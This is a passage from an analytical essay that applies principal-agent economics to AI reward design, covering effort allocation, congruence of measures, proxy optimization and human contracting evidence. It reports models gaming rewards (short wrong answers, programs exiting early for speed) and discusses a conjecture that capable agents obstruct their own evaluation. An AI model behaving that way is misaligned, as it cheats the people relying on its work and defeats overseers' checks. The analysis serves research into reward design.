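The corollary fails in the other direction too. Take a job with two qualities that the principal values at 1 each. The reward covers only one of them, at a weight of 0.8, and λ is again 0.5. The effective weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and their squares are 0.81 and 0.25, so the scored quality gets 0.81/1.06, or about 76 per cent, of the effort, compared with a first best of 50 per cent. The agent puts too much effort into this quality even though the reward undervalues it, because effort withdrawn from the other quality can only go to this one.

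Over-investment has two sources, a missing quality and an inflated weight, and the invoice job contains both. If the reward had given tests and documentation a weight of exactly 1 and left out only maintainability, the efforts would have been 40 on tests, 40 on documentation and 10 on maintainability. Each scored quality gets ten extra units purely because maintainability is missing. The inflated weight on tests then draws effort from the other two qualities, and documentation loses about as much as it had gained, which is why its 29.4 units are almost correct.

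A designer who sees an agent overdoing something should know which of the two causes is responsible. Reducing the weight on tests will help if that weight is inflated. But if the excess is effort displaced from maintainability, reducing the weight will shift part of that effort to documentation, which may not need it.

Wang and Huang also propose ranking the qualities by D, from the greatest risk of neglect to the greatest risk of excess. The correction does not change that ranking. When every quality has the same principal weight and the same returns to effort, as here, the quality with the highest D gets the most effort. The correction moves only the dividing line between too little and too much effort, and finding that line requires all of the weights at once.

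Excess length is a familiar problem in language models. *RLAR* reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge consistently wrote outputs 30 per cent longer than those of models trained partly on rule-based rewards. If extra length is worth nothing to the reader, its principal weight is zero and its D is infinite, so any reward for it produces too much. The comparison shows that the choice of reward changed the length, but not how much of the extra text was useless, although *RLAR* treats the extra length as a bias of the judge.

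### When one reward is much easier to earn

In the example, effort is equally productive for every quality, but usually some qualities are easier to improve than others. Writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one, and it is easy to make a program fast if it can exit without doing its task.

In this model, ease alone doesn't distort effort, because the principal would also want the agent to spend more on a quality that yields more for the same effort. But ease magnifies a mistake in the reward's weights. Suppose a principal values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the reward gives each a weight of 1, and λ is 1. With equal ease, the agent spends half its effort on correctness, while the first best is about 99 per cent. If effort on brevity is three times as productive, the first best for correctness falls only to 90 per cent, but the agent's share falls to 10 per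 cent.

Li and colleagues found a collapse of this kind in real training. They rewarded models for correct answers and added a second reward, such as one for answers of fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). A small Qwen model trained only for correctness took 205 tokens to work out that the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21 is 4. The same model trained on the sum of the two rewards answered "1" in 8 tokens. Other models learned to write programs that solved nothing and exited at once, which earned a reward for speed. The failure in the first case came from adding the two rewards with equal weight, since each reward correctly measured what it was meant to measure.

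Their theoretical explanation uses a choice between two ways of answering. A quick answer always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability η. An answer with full reasoning is correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ and is short with probability η. So η is the chance that one answer satisfies both rewards, and ρ measures how often reasoning succeeds in the remaining cases. If the two rewards are simply added, the quick answer's average advantage is

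(1 − η)(1 − ρ),

which is positive unless one of the probabilities is 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, reasoning gives the right answer 91 per cent of the time and earns 1.01 on average. The quick answer is right 10 per cent of the time and earns 1.10. Li and colleagues prove that an averaged version of GRPO then converges on the quick answer from any starting point, and that the same happens under any rule which treats the two rewards alike and pays something for earning just one.

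At the start of the simulation, the model reasons 45 per cent of the time, answers quickly 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise does something that earns no reward. Training first increases reasoning, because reasoning also earns more than nothing, and only later shifts the model towards quick answers. If correctness counts for 0.9 of the true value and brevity for 0.1, that value rises before it falls. A developer who checked only the early part of the run would have seen steady improvement.

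This differs from the invoice job, where every quality kept some effort because diminishing returns made it worthwhile to do a little of everything. When the agent instead chooses between whole strategies, a small difference in average reward is enough to make it use only one of them. Training on real tasks probably involves both kinds of choice, so Wang and Huang's model, which divides effort smoothly, may understate how abruptly a quality can stop getting any effort.

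In the two-strategy model, reasoning wins as long as the weight on brevity is below ρ, so a smaller weight seems the natural correction. But ρ varies with the problem and the AI model, which may be why Li and colleagues found that a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed for another. They also found that lower weights delayed the collapse without preventing it. The two-strategy model explains this less well, though it might if some problems are so hard that ρ is close to zero and almost any weight on brevity is too high.

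Brevity and correctness were also compatible to some extent. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 58.1 per cent of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0 per cent when they added the brevity and correctness rewards together. Its answers were also 44 per cent shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

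### How closely the reward points the same way

Economists reduced the whole comparison to one number long before anyone trained language models. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied pay that depends on something other than the principal's real objective. Such pay generally fails to produce first-best incentives even when the agent is indifferent to risk, which makes the result more useful for AI than the older theory of motivation and insurance. The size of the loss depends on how closely the measure is aligned with the objective, which this literature calls *congruence* (or congruity).

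Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a compact version with two tasks, which extends to any number. The principal values the work at the sum of the wᵢqᵢ but can pay only for a measure equal to the sum of the rᵢqᵢ, with a bonus b for each unit of the measure. The agent has no fixed budget and chooses how much of each quality to produce, at a personal cost of ½qᵢ². An extra unit of quality i brings the agent brᵢ and costs qᵢ, so the agent stops at qᵢ = brᵢ.

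The total surplus, which is the value of the work less the cost of doing it, is then

b Σwᵢrᵢ − ½b² Σrᵢ².

The best bonus is Σwᵢrᵢ/Σrᵢ², which leaves a surplus of (Σwᵢrᵢ)²/(2Σrᵢ²). In the first best, qᵢ equals wᵢ and the surplus is ½Σwᵢ². Dividing one by the other gives the largest share of the first-best surplus that any bonus on this measure can achieve:

(Σwᵢrᵢ)² / (Σrᵢ² × Σwᵢ²) = cos²θ.

Here θ is the angle between the two lists of weights when they are drawn as arrows from the same point. Budde derives the squared cosine this way in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (2006), from a surplus formula that he credits to Feltham and Xie (1994). He credits Baker with promoting the cosine itself as a measure of congruence.

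Gibbons illustrates the angle with simple cases. If two tasks matter equally and the measure records only one, the bonus can achieve at most half of the possible surplus. The same is true if only one task matters and the measure counts both, because the agent then works on a useless task. If the measure records only a task that doesn't matter, the angle is 90 degrees and the bonus creates no value.

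For the invoice job, Σwᵢrᵢ is 3.2, Σrᵢ² is 5.44 and Σwᵢ² is 3. The share is 3.2²/(5.44 × 3), or about 63 per cent, and the angle is about 38 degrees. With the best bonus, about 0.59, the agent produces 1.18 of tests passed, 0.71 of documentation and no maintainability. The first best is 1 of each. Documentation again gets too little, even though its reward weight is higher than its principal weight.

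The loss is now 37 per cent, where the earlier calculation gave 7, but the two calculations are similar. If output is the square root of effort, producing an amount q takes q² of effort, which is Gibbons's cost function apart from the factor of a half. With a fixed budget, the amounts are proportional to the effective weights, and the principal keeps a share of the first-best value equal to the plain cosine of the angle between v and w. That cosine is 0.93 for the invoice job because half of the agent's behaviour follows the company's aims, which brings the effective weights closer to the company's own. Without that effect, at a λ of 1, the cosine would be 0.79 and the loss 21 per cent.

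The rest of the gap arises because the agent in Gibbons's model can work less. A strong bonus tied to a badly aligned measure mostly encourages the wrong work, so the principal does best to offer a weaker bonus and accept less work overall. Whether a coding agent fits this model or one with a fixed budget depends on what makes it stop working. An agent that always runs until it reaches a token limit has a fixed budget. An agent that decides when to stop, after training that penalized every token, is closer to the one in Gibbons's model.

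In Gibbons's version, even a poor measure can be worth using, because a worker who dislikes effort does nothing without a bonus. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent spends its whole budget whatever the reward is, and an agent with a λ of zero divides it perfectly. Taken literally, the model gives no reason to train on the reward. It leaves out the reason developers do so, which is that training makes the AI better at the work. This amounts to a larger budget or more output from the same effort.

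Alignment is also different from correlation. In Gibbons's example, a division's earnings move with the firm's share price because the business cycle affects both. Paying the division's managers based on earnings would still lead them to neglect the long run, which the share price reflects but earnings don't. Similarly, test scores and maintainability may correlate strongly across a thousand coding tasks because both are high on easy tasks and low on hard ones. But the test score is a good reward for maintainability only if the actions that raise the score also make the code easier to change.

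*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk, and Budde shows how the two combine. The surplus equals the first-best surplus times cos²θ times a factor that depends on how noisy the measure is and how much the agent dislikes risk. For an agent indifferent to risk, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, that factor is 1 and only the angle θ reduces the surplus, although noise can still slow training.

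Budde's main warning is that the angle between the weights is the right one to use only if the tasks are independent and equally hard for the agent. More generally, the relevant angle is between the effort the principal wants and the effort the measure brings about. If each unit of maintainability were four times as hard for the agent as a unit of the other two qualities, the first best would contain much less of it, leaving it out of the reward would do less harm, and the attainable share would rise from 63 to about 84 per cent. The angle between the weights can be even less reliable when effort on one task makes another easier.

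### Whether one overall score can be enough

The angle also helps to assess Wang and Huang's claim that a single overall mark leaves almost all of the qualities uncontrolled. They argue geometrically that the agent can improve only along the direction in which the mark rises fastest, and that the mark does not control any direction at right angles to it. They conclude that the judge controls 1/N of the qualities when there are N of them.

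The geometry is correct but the conclusion doesn't follow, because in the model a single mark is enough if it is exactly proportional to the value of the work to the company. Suppose it is. Changes at right angles to the mark then leave the company no better or worse off, so nobody needs to control them. An example is slightly more documentation and correspondingly less of something else the company values equally. The angle θ is zero, every quality has the same D, and the agent divides its budget as in the first best.

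*Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) proves a related result for a principal with an unbiased measure of each task. If doubling all of the agent's efforts always multiplies their cost by the same factor, the best linear contract pays for each task in proportion to the principal's own weight on it, whichever tasks the agent finds easy. With quadratic costs, the payment rates are exactly half the weights. They are halved because the principal pays with its own money, which hardly matters to a developer whose rewards are only numbers.

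More outputs don't help if they combine badly. In the invoice job, the separate scores for tests and documentation limit the surplus to 63 per cent. A single judge that added 1 point for each unit of tests passed or documentation and 0.8 for each unit of maintainability would allow 99 per cent. Even a rubric with 26 criteria is reduced to one number before it reaches the training procedure, and the weights in that sum determine the angle. Real judges will often get the angle wrong, because a judge that doesn't detect a quality gives it a weight of zero. Extra outputs would fix this only if they made the judge assess something it had been missing.

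The number of qualities that a reward covers still matters. If all N qualities are equally valuable and equally hard to improve, and the reward covers K of them in the right proportions, then cos²θ is exactly K/N. For the collection of 50 tools with 295 qualities and 100 checks, that is 34 per cent. But this result depends heavily on the qualities being equally valuable, because the formula squares each of the principal's weights. If each of the 195 unchecked qualities mattered a tenth as much as a checked one, the attainable share would be 98 per cent.

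## When effort on one quality helps or hurts another

An agent that reads the existing code carefully before adding the invoice export will find it easier both to pass the tests and to write the documentation. An agent close to its token limit has to choose between the two tasks. A model with a fixed budget and separate qualities captures only this trade-off. When qualities interact, rewarding one can also increase effort on another that is unrewarded, sometimes beyond what the principal would want.

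### Substitutes and complements

Holmstrom and Milgrom introduce the problem with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that standardized tests measure. Who is right depends partly on whether effort on one kind of teaching makes the other harder or easier.

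Let e₁ be a teacher's effort on basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and e₂ the effort on higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The teacher earns a bonus b for each unit of measured performance and bears a cost of effort C(e₁, e₂). C₁₂ is the amount by which one more unit of e₁ raises the cost of the next unit of e₂. The tasks are *substitutes* if C₁₂ is positive, as when a morning of drills leaves the teacher too tired to lead a discussion, and *complements* if it is negative, as when half the work of preparing the discussion is already done once the drills are ready. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of the next unit of each kind of effort rises as the teacher does more of it.

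The teacher adds basic-skills work until the next unit costs b. The other task earns nothing, so the teacher adds to it only until the next unit costs nothing. If e₁ then rises by one unit, e₂ must fall by C₁₂/C₂₂ to keep that cost at zero. To the principal, another unit of basic skills is therefore worth w₁ directly, less w₂C₁₂/C₂₂ for its effect on the other task. This net value is the top line of the formula for the best bonus:

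b = (w₁ − w₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + aσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here a is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the measure. The denominator is larger, and the bonus smaller, when the measure is noisier, the agent is more averse to risk, or effort responds less to pay. For an agent indifferent to risk, the denominator is 1 and the best bonus is w₁ − w₂C₁₂/C₂₂, which is below w₁ when the tasks are substitutes and above it when they are complements.

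This formula has a separate term only for interactions in the agent's costs. A company may find documentation more useful when the code works, but that affects the formula only through the values of w₁ and w₂.

### Both signs in numbers

Suppose that the cost is

C = ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ce₁e₂,

so that C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is c. Both principal weights are 1, and the agent is indifferent to risk. The best bonus is then 1 − c, which is 0.5 for substitutes with c = 0.5 and 1.5 for complements with c = −0.5.

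When the tasks are substitutes, we must also assume that the agent gets some benefit from the unmeasured task. The formula applies only if the agent puts some effort into both tasks, and without that benefit the agent would drop the unmeasured one at any positive bonus. Lowering the bonus would then preserve no effort on that task, so the best bonus would be 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. For the substitutes in the table below, the agent likes that work enough to reduce the cost by 0.5e₂. Any of the principal's aims that an AI system has absorbed could have the same effect.

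| Tasks | Bonus | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Substitutes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Substitutes | First best | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Complements | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Complements | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Complements | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Complements | 4 | 5.33 | 2.67 | −2.67 |
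| Complements | First best | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the two kinds of effort are substitutes, a bonus equal to the full value of the measured task does worse than no bonus, because it drives the unmeasured effort to zero. When they are complements, a higher bonus increases both. At a bonus of 4, the agent puts 2.67 units of effort into the unmeasured quality, above the first best of 2, even though that effort earns nothing. Measured effort reaches 5.33 units, and the work costs more than it is worth.

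Wang and Huang accept that an unrewarded quality can "free-ride" on effort spent on a related one. They argue that this reduces the neglect but doesn't eliminate it, as long as some unrewarded qualities are imperfectly correlated with all the rewarded ones. Their argument depends on the agent having a fixed budget. The agent in the table can increase its total effort, so it could put too much into every quality.

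It is therefore useful to know the sign of C₁₂ before changing a reward. In the invoice job, it could be positive or negative. Understanding the code base helps with every quality, but adding a special case to pass one awkward test makes the code harder to maintain.

### When the best bonus is zero

The formula gives a negative bonus if the unmeasured task is valuable enough, which with c = 0.5 means worth more than twice as much as the measured one. The principal would like to discourage the measured work, but an agent who can freely lower their score will do that and collect the payment. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best bonus can then be zero, even though the measured task is desirable and the measure is perfectly accurate.

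They get a stronger result from home remodelling. Contracts with homeowners seldom reward finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive and commercial construction contracts commonly do reward it. Their explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, while a homeowner has no measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The proof makes three assumptions:

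- The contractor's cost depends only on total hours, however the contractor divides them.
- The contractor will willingly work some number of hours for a fixed wage.
- A job with no attention to the unmeasured qualities is worthless.

Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are split, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for speed, however small, gives the contractor a reason to spend every hour on speed, and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for speed moves all the hours away from speed and also makes the contractor work less. The fixed wage is therefore best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway, which would nullify a deadline clause.

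The sudden collapse happens only if the contractor does not care at all how the hours are divided. A contractor with even a mild preference for careful work would ignore a small enough bonus. A language model that has learned to follow instructions probably has a similar tendency, so a slight reward for passing tests won't necessarily make it stop writing documentation. Weakening incentives is a practical choice with its own drawbacks, since a developer who rewards nothing also gives up the skill that training brings.

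### What stronger optimization does

Whether greater ability makes neglect worse depends on what the added ability consists of. In the invoice job with three qualities, if the budget doubles to 180 units while the reward reliance, λ, stays at 0.5, each quality keeps its share of the effort. Effort on maintainability then rises from 6.1 to 12.1 units, and the value of the work to the company rises from 15.3 to 21.6. If the budget instead stays at 90 and λ rises to 1, so that the agent pursues the reward more closely, maintainability gets no effort and the value falls to 13.0.

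*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. A robot receives a proxy, a fixed objective that covers only some of the attributes, and increases its score on it until the score can't go any higher. The results don't depend on which optimization algorithm the robot uses.

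The paper first proves that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

Their main theorem shows that, under a condition called *compactness*, the person's utility ends up at or below any chosen level, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Compactness means roughly that a large enough change in any direction would either require more resources than are available or push utility below the chosen level. The condition holds if the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, values and resource use add up across attributes, and raising any attribute always uses at least some minimum of resources.

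Their example is a content recommendation system whose designer values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Resources limit the sum of their squares to 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement pushes those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. Optimizing this proxy would lose almost 4 points of value if the system began at 3, 3, 6 and 6, but gain about 2 if it began at 3 of each.

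Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as a case of their theorem, but it illustrates only the rise and fall. The possible loss is limited because negative amounts also have positive squares and so use up resources.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* raises two objections to the theorem. One is that the theorem guarantees harm only if some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, and often it can't. In his example, value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither amount can be negative, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. Optimizing the proxy ends at about 4.25 of x and no y. That is worse than a starting point of 3 of each, which has a value of 6, but slightly better than 2 of each, which has a value of 4.

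His other objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. A function that compresses x + y into the range from 0 to 1 ranks outcomes the same way as before, so optimizing the proxy leads to the same disappointing outcome, but the theorem no longer applies.

Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every feasible world where it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This condition is easier to apply to a real job than compactness. For the export, the company can ask whether any gain in test results would make up for code that nobody could ever change. The result is still about the long run, and Neth acknowledges that it doesn't show how soon the harm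 arrives.

Both versions also assume that qualities compete, because more of any quality always uses resources and so lowering one always frees some. The model therefore leaves out strong complements, where effort on one quality helps another. For example, if tidy code makes tests easier to pass, an agent that let the code decay would eventually fail tests, so it would have a reason to keep the code somewhat tidy even if nobody rewarded tidiness.

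Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid this result. The first is for the robot to hold every missing attribute constant, so that any gain on a well-chosen proxy is a gain in true utility, but this is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. The second is for the person to revise the proxy as the work proceeds. This guarantees nothing if the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the safest choice is then to switch it off at once. If the robot sacrifices missing attributes only to raise the ones in the proxy, the person can keep increasing true utility by always choosing the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, provided the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Neth objects that revising the proxy this way requires measuring every attribute at some point, and the proxy was used because that is difficult.

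### Agents that weaken the evaluation

In all these models the agent takes its evaluation as given, but people don't always do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to the statewide test in order to improve her own rating. Her students' scores were then a worse measure of what they had learned.

Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable AI agents will begin to weaken their own evaluation. In the ordinary case, which they call the *Goodhart regime*, the evaluation is fixed and agents shift effort towards whatever it covers. In the *Campbell regime*, agents also use resources to make their work harder to assess, for instance by producing output too intricate for the evaluator to follow. The evaluation then covers less as the agents improve, and the principal may be unable to repair it fast enough.

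The argument is that an agent with a small budget puts all of it into productive work, because the marginal return is higher there than on obstruction. As the budget grows, the marginal return on productive work falls, until at some threshold obstruction has the higher return. A second conjecture is that just above this threshold, a more capable agent could leave the principal worse off, which Wang and Huang call a capability trap.

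Wang and Huang acknowledge that neither conjecture has been proved. They haven't shown that the net benefit of obstruction rises steadily enough to produce a single threshold, and they describe their assumption that coverage falls with capability as plausible but deniable. The argument also has an earlier gap. In their basic model, a quality that drops out of the evaluation stops earning reward, so an agent that reduced coverage would lower its own payoff. Obstruction can benefit the agent only if the evaluator gives credit for what it can't assess. Many evaluators may well do that, but this is an added assumption and doesn't follow from the division of effort.

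A milder version of this problem can occur without obstruction. More capable agents produce longer and more complicated work, and an evaluator with fixed abilities will probably miss more of it. A developer would see coverage fall in either case, but the agent would be responding to an incentive to reduce it only in the case of obstruction.

### Whether an AI system has effort to divide

Wang and Huang argue that their model can apply to a language model, even though a language model doesn't get tired or prefer leisure. Their model needs only a computation budget and an agent that behaves *as if* it were maximizing a weighted sum. They suggest a test borrowed from the study of consumers. Researchers would vary the token budget and the relative number of tokens that different kinds of work require, then check whether the agent's choices are consistent. If the agent picks one mix of work when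 the budget also allowed a second, it should not later pick the second when the first would take fewer tokens.

Different resources are scarce when a model is used and when it is trained. While a model works on a job, tokens are limited and cost money. The context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once, is also limited, so long test logs can crowd out a style guide. These limits make qualities substitutes, but only when the agent is near them. In training, the number of updates and the capacity of the model's parameters are limited. An update that improves one behaviour may weaken another, but better reasoning probably helps with most qualities. Two qualities could therefore be complements in training but substitutes on the job.

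Two experiments from 2026 tested whether models respond to offers of reward in the prompt. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each answer could use at most 2,048 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Neither offering money for each correct answer nor telling the model to behave like a human participant detectably changed accuracy.

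That result is weaker than it looks. On four of the tasks the models already averaged 90 per cent or more, which left little room to improve. On the hardest three they averaged between 25 and 37 per cent, but they may have failed because they lacked the ability, in which case more effort wouldn't have helped. Each task also had a single correct answer, so the experiment couldn't show effort moving from one quality to another.

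In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese, all of which can be better or worse by degrees. Each model had first chosen between many pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and its choices formed a consistent ranking. The writing prompt then promised that if the model's text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared the texts written for high-ranked outcomes with those written for low-ranked ones.

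| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Clear effects in the expected direction, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea to do well or no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The 28 cases pair each of seven models with each of four tasks. The improvement after the plea shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it. Some of the improvement may have come from length, since the plea made incident reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer ones. Even so, the models had something like unused effort, which they applied when given an instruction but not when promised an outcome.

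However, when the prize would fund something harmful, the text won only 40.5 per cent of the time against a version with no stated cause, so consequences described in a prompt can affect quality. The most likely explanation is that the prompt triggers habits formed in training, since Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. A promise in a prompt, unlike a reward in training, doesn't change the model's parameters unless the developer later trains on the result. Neither experiment trained a model, so this explanation remains an inference, but it fits the view that incentives act mainly through training. A company that offers its coding agent a tip for good documentation will probably gain little from the tip, but a plain request may work.

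### What principal-agent models can show about AI

In 2020, economists and AI safety researchers debated online how far this theory can support forecasts about advanced AI. The debate concerned *agency rents*, the extra benefit an agent gets because the principal can't monitor it perfectly. The economist Robin Hanson argued that economists already have a large and robust literature on such failures, so anyone who expects AI to be radically different should have to justify that expectation. Some of his critics replied that these models rarely include an agent more capable than its principal. The models also usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which excludes the surprises that worry AI researchers.

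The critics added that rents measure only what an agent takes while doing its job, so a model of the job alone would not capture damage done later. In a scenario proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, AI systems earn ordinary rents and later do damage with the influence they have accumulated.

Hanson answered that critics can fault any theory for its assumptions, and that economists could add an unaware principal to their models if existing ones miss something. His opponents doubted that economists would learn much from this, since the conclusion would follow almost directly from whatever surprise the modeller had put in. He replied that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions also follow directly.

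On the narrower question of how an agent divides its effort, the critics' most relevant point is that the results are fragile. Changing C₁₂ from 0.5 to −0.5 reversed how a larger bonus affected the unrewarded quality. A developer can use such a model to identify which interaction to measure, but not to learn whether that interaction is positive or negative.

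## What delegated human work shows

Governments were paying contractors for work whose quality is hard to specify long before companies gave such work to coding agents. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models the choice between a private contractor and a public employee. Under a single contract, the contractor puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality. In the model, each cost cut damages quality directly, but time spent on cutting costs takes nothing away from improving quality.

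### How one contract produces both errors

A government signs a contract for a basic service, such as running a prison for five years, at a fixed price. The contract can't cover every change that the contractor might make later. The contractor can put effort e into cheaper ways of working, which save S(e) but reduce quality by an amount worth H(e) to the government. They can also put effort i into improvements, which are worth Q(i) after any extra running costs. Each unit of effort costs 1, so the first best maximizes

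S(e) − H(e) + Q(i) − e − i,

which requires S′(e) − H′(e) = 1 and Q′(i) = 1.

Both sides can see what the contractor has done, but neither could prove it in court. The contractor runs the prison and can introduce a saving without asking anyone. Because the price is fixed, the contractor keeps the whole saving while the government bears the harm. An improvement earns nothing under the contract, so the contractor has to negotiate an extra payment for it, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximizes

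S(e) + ½Q(i) − e − i,

and stops where S′(e) = 1 and ½Q′(i) = 1. The harm has dropped out of the first condition, and half of the gain has dropped out of the second.

Suppose that S is 4√e, H is 2√e and Q is 4√i. The efficient amount of cost-cutting solves 2/√e − 1/√e = 1, which gives e = 1. The contractor solves 2/√e = 1 and chooses e = 4. For quality, the efficient amount solves 2/√i = 1, which gives i = 4. The contractor solves 1/√i = 1 and chooses i = 1.

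A public employee needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, so the harm from a cost cut comes up in the negotiation and the employee takes it into account. But the employee gets at most half of any net gain, and less if the government could carry out the idea with someone else. If a fraction k of the gain depends on keeping this employee, the conditions are (k/2)(S′ − H′) = 1 and (k/2)Q′ = 1.

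| Who does the work | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort | Money saved | Net change in quality | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 1 | 4 | 4 | +6 | 5 |
| Private contractor | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Public employee, k = 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | +3 | 3.75 |
| Public employee, k = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | +1.5 | 2.19 |

With these numbers, the public employee does better than the contractor if k is above about 0.74. Beyond this example, the contractor is always cheaper but may deliver higher or lower quality than the public employee. Public provision is better when cost cuts do a lot of harm and either improvements matter little or the employee is hard to replace.

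Hart and colleagues assume that a further cost cut never does more harm than it saves, although they accept that failing to train prison guards might. If H were 5√e, the first best would contain no cost-cutting at all. The contractor would still choose 4, saving 8 and doing harm worth 10. (They also assume that harm grows at a steady or rising rate. The square root breaks that assumption, but the conditions still give the right answer here because savings minus harm have diminishing returns.)

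### Prisons

Prison contracts are long and detailed but still leave important things unspecified. The American Correctional Association publishes 463 standards for prisons, of which 38 are mandatory for accreditation, and governments can write them into contracts. The standards specify the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals, but little about the use of force beyond that it should be a last resort and never a punishment. A 1990 contract for a private prison in Tennessee required that, during the first year of operation, a quarter of the security staff have a year's experience, but otherwise left the contractor a lot of freedom to save money on staff.

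Private prisons in the United States were then perhaps 10 per cent cheaper per prisoner than public ones. Labour made up about two-thirds of the cost, and public guards earned roughly 15 per cent more than private ones, which accounts for the whole difference. The savings therefore came mainly from staffing, one of the areas the contracts specified least.

The evidence that quality suffered is thin. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over 15 months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the public ones, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state still rated all three prisons highly and put little weight on these figures, because the prisons may have reported incidents differently. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico favoured the private one. In New Jersey, the company ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration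 detention centre partly by assuming lower wages. It hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract turned out to allow. When a riot broke out there in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. But ESMOR also broke the contract's training requirements, and the government did little to enforce them, so gaps in the contract explain only part of this failure.

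Hart and colleagues say that no systematic evidence was available, and a comparison of three prisons can't establish that private ownership caused the injuries. Their case against private prisons rests mostly on the model and a judgement that cost cuts in prisons do about as much harm as they save and that there is little room for improvements. They consider this case strongest for maximum-security prisons, where guards rely most on the threat of force. The same reasoning favours private contractors for rubbish collection, where cheaper staff do little harm, and for weapons, where the government can write performance requirements into the contract.

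### Where people put the extra effort

An experiment can show more directly whether people neglect what nobody pays for. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) tested the long-disputed policy of paying teachers by their students' results. For two years, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 Kenyan primary schools, chosen at random from 100. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. They depended on the average district exam score of all pupils in grades 4 to 8. To discourage schools from letting weak pupils drop out, a pupil who missed an exam was counted as scoring 15 out of 100, or zero in English.

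By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools. (A rise of 0.1 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) The dropout rate didn't change, and most of the rise came from pupils who were already enrolled and now sat the exam. Participation rose by 7 percentage points. Pupils who took part scored 38 on average, while an absent pupil would have been given about 13 across the seven subjects, so the extra participation added 0.07 × 25, or nearly 1.8 marks, to the school average. Better scores among those who sat the exam added only about 1 mark.

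The prizes didn't reward teacher attendance, homework or learning that the district exams missed, but none of these got measurably worse. Teachers in the comparison schools were absent about 20 per cent of the time, and attendance was no different in the prize schools. Three-quarters of teachers said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils' answers about homework showed no difference. On a separate exam that didn't count towards the prizes and mostly required pupils to write their own answers, the estimated effect in the second year was about zero. Pupils in the prize schools gained more on multiple-choice questions than on the others, probably because teachers told them never to leave a blank. The gain on the district exams was uncertain, and Glewwe and colleagues can't exclude a moderate improvement in general learning.

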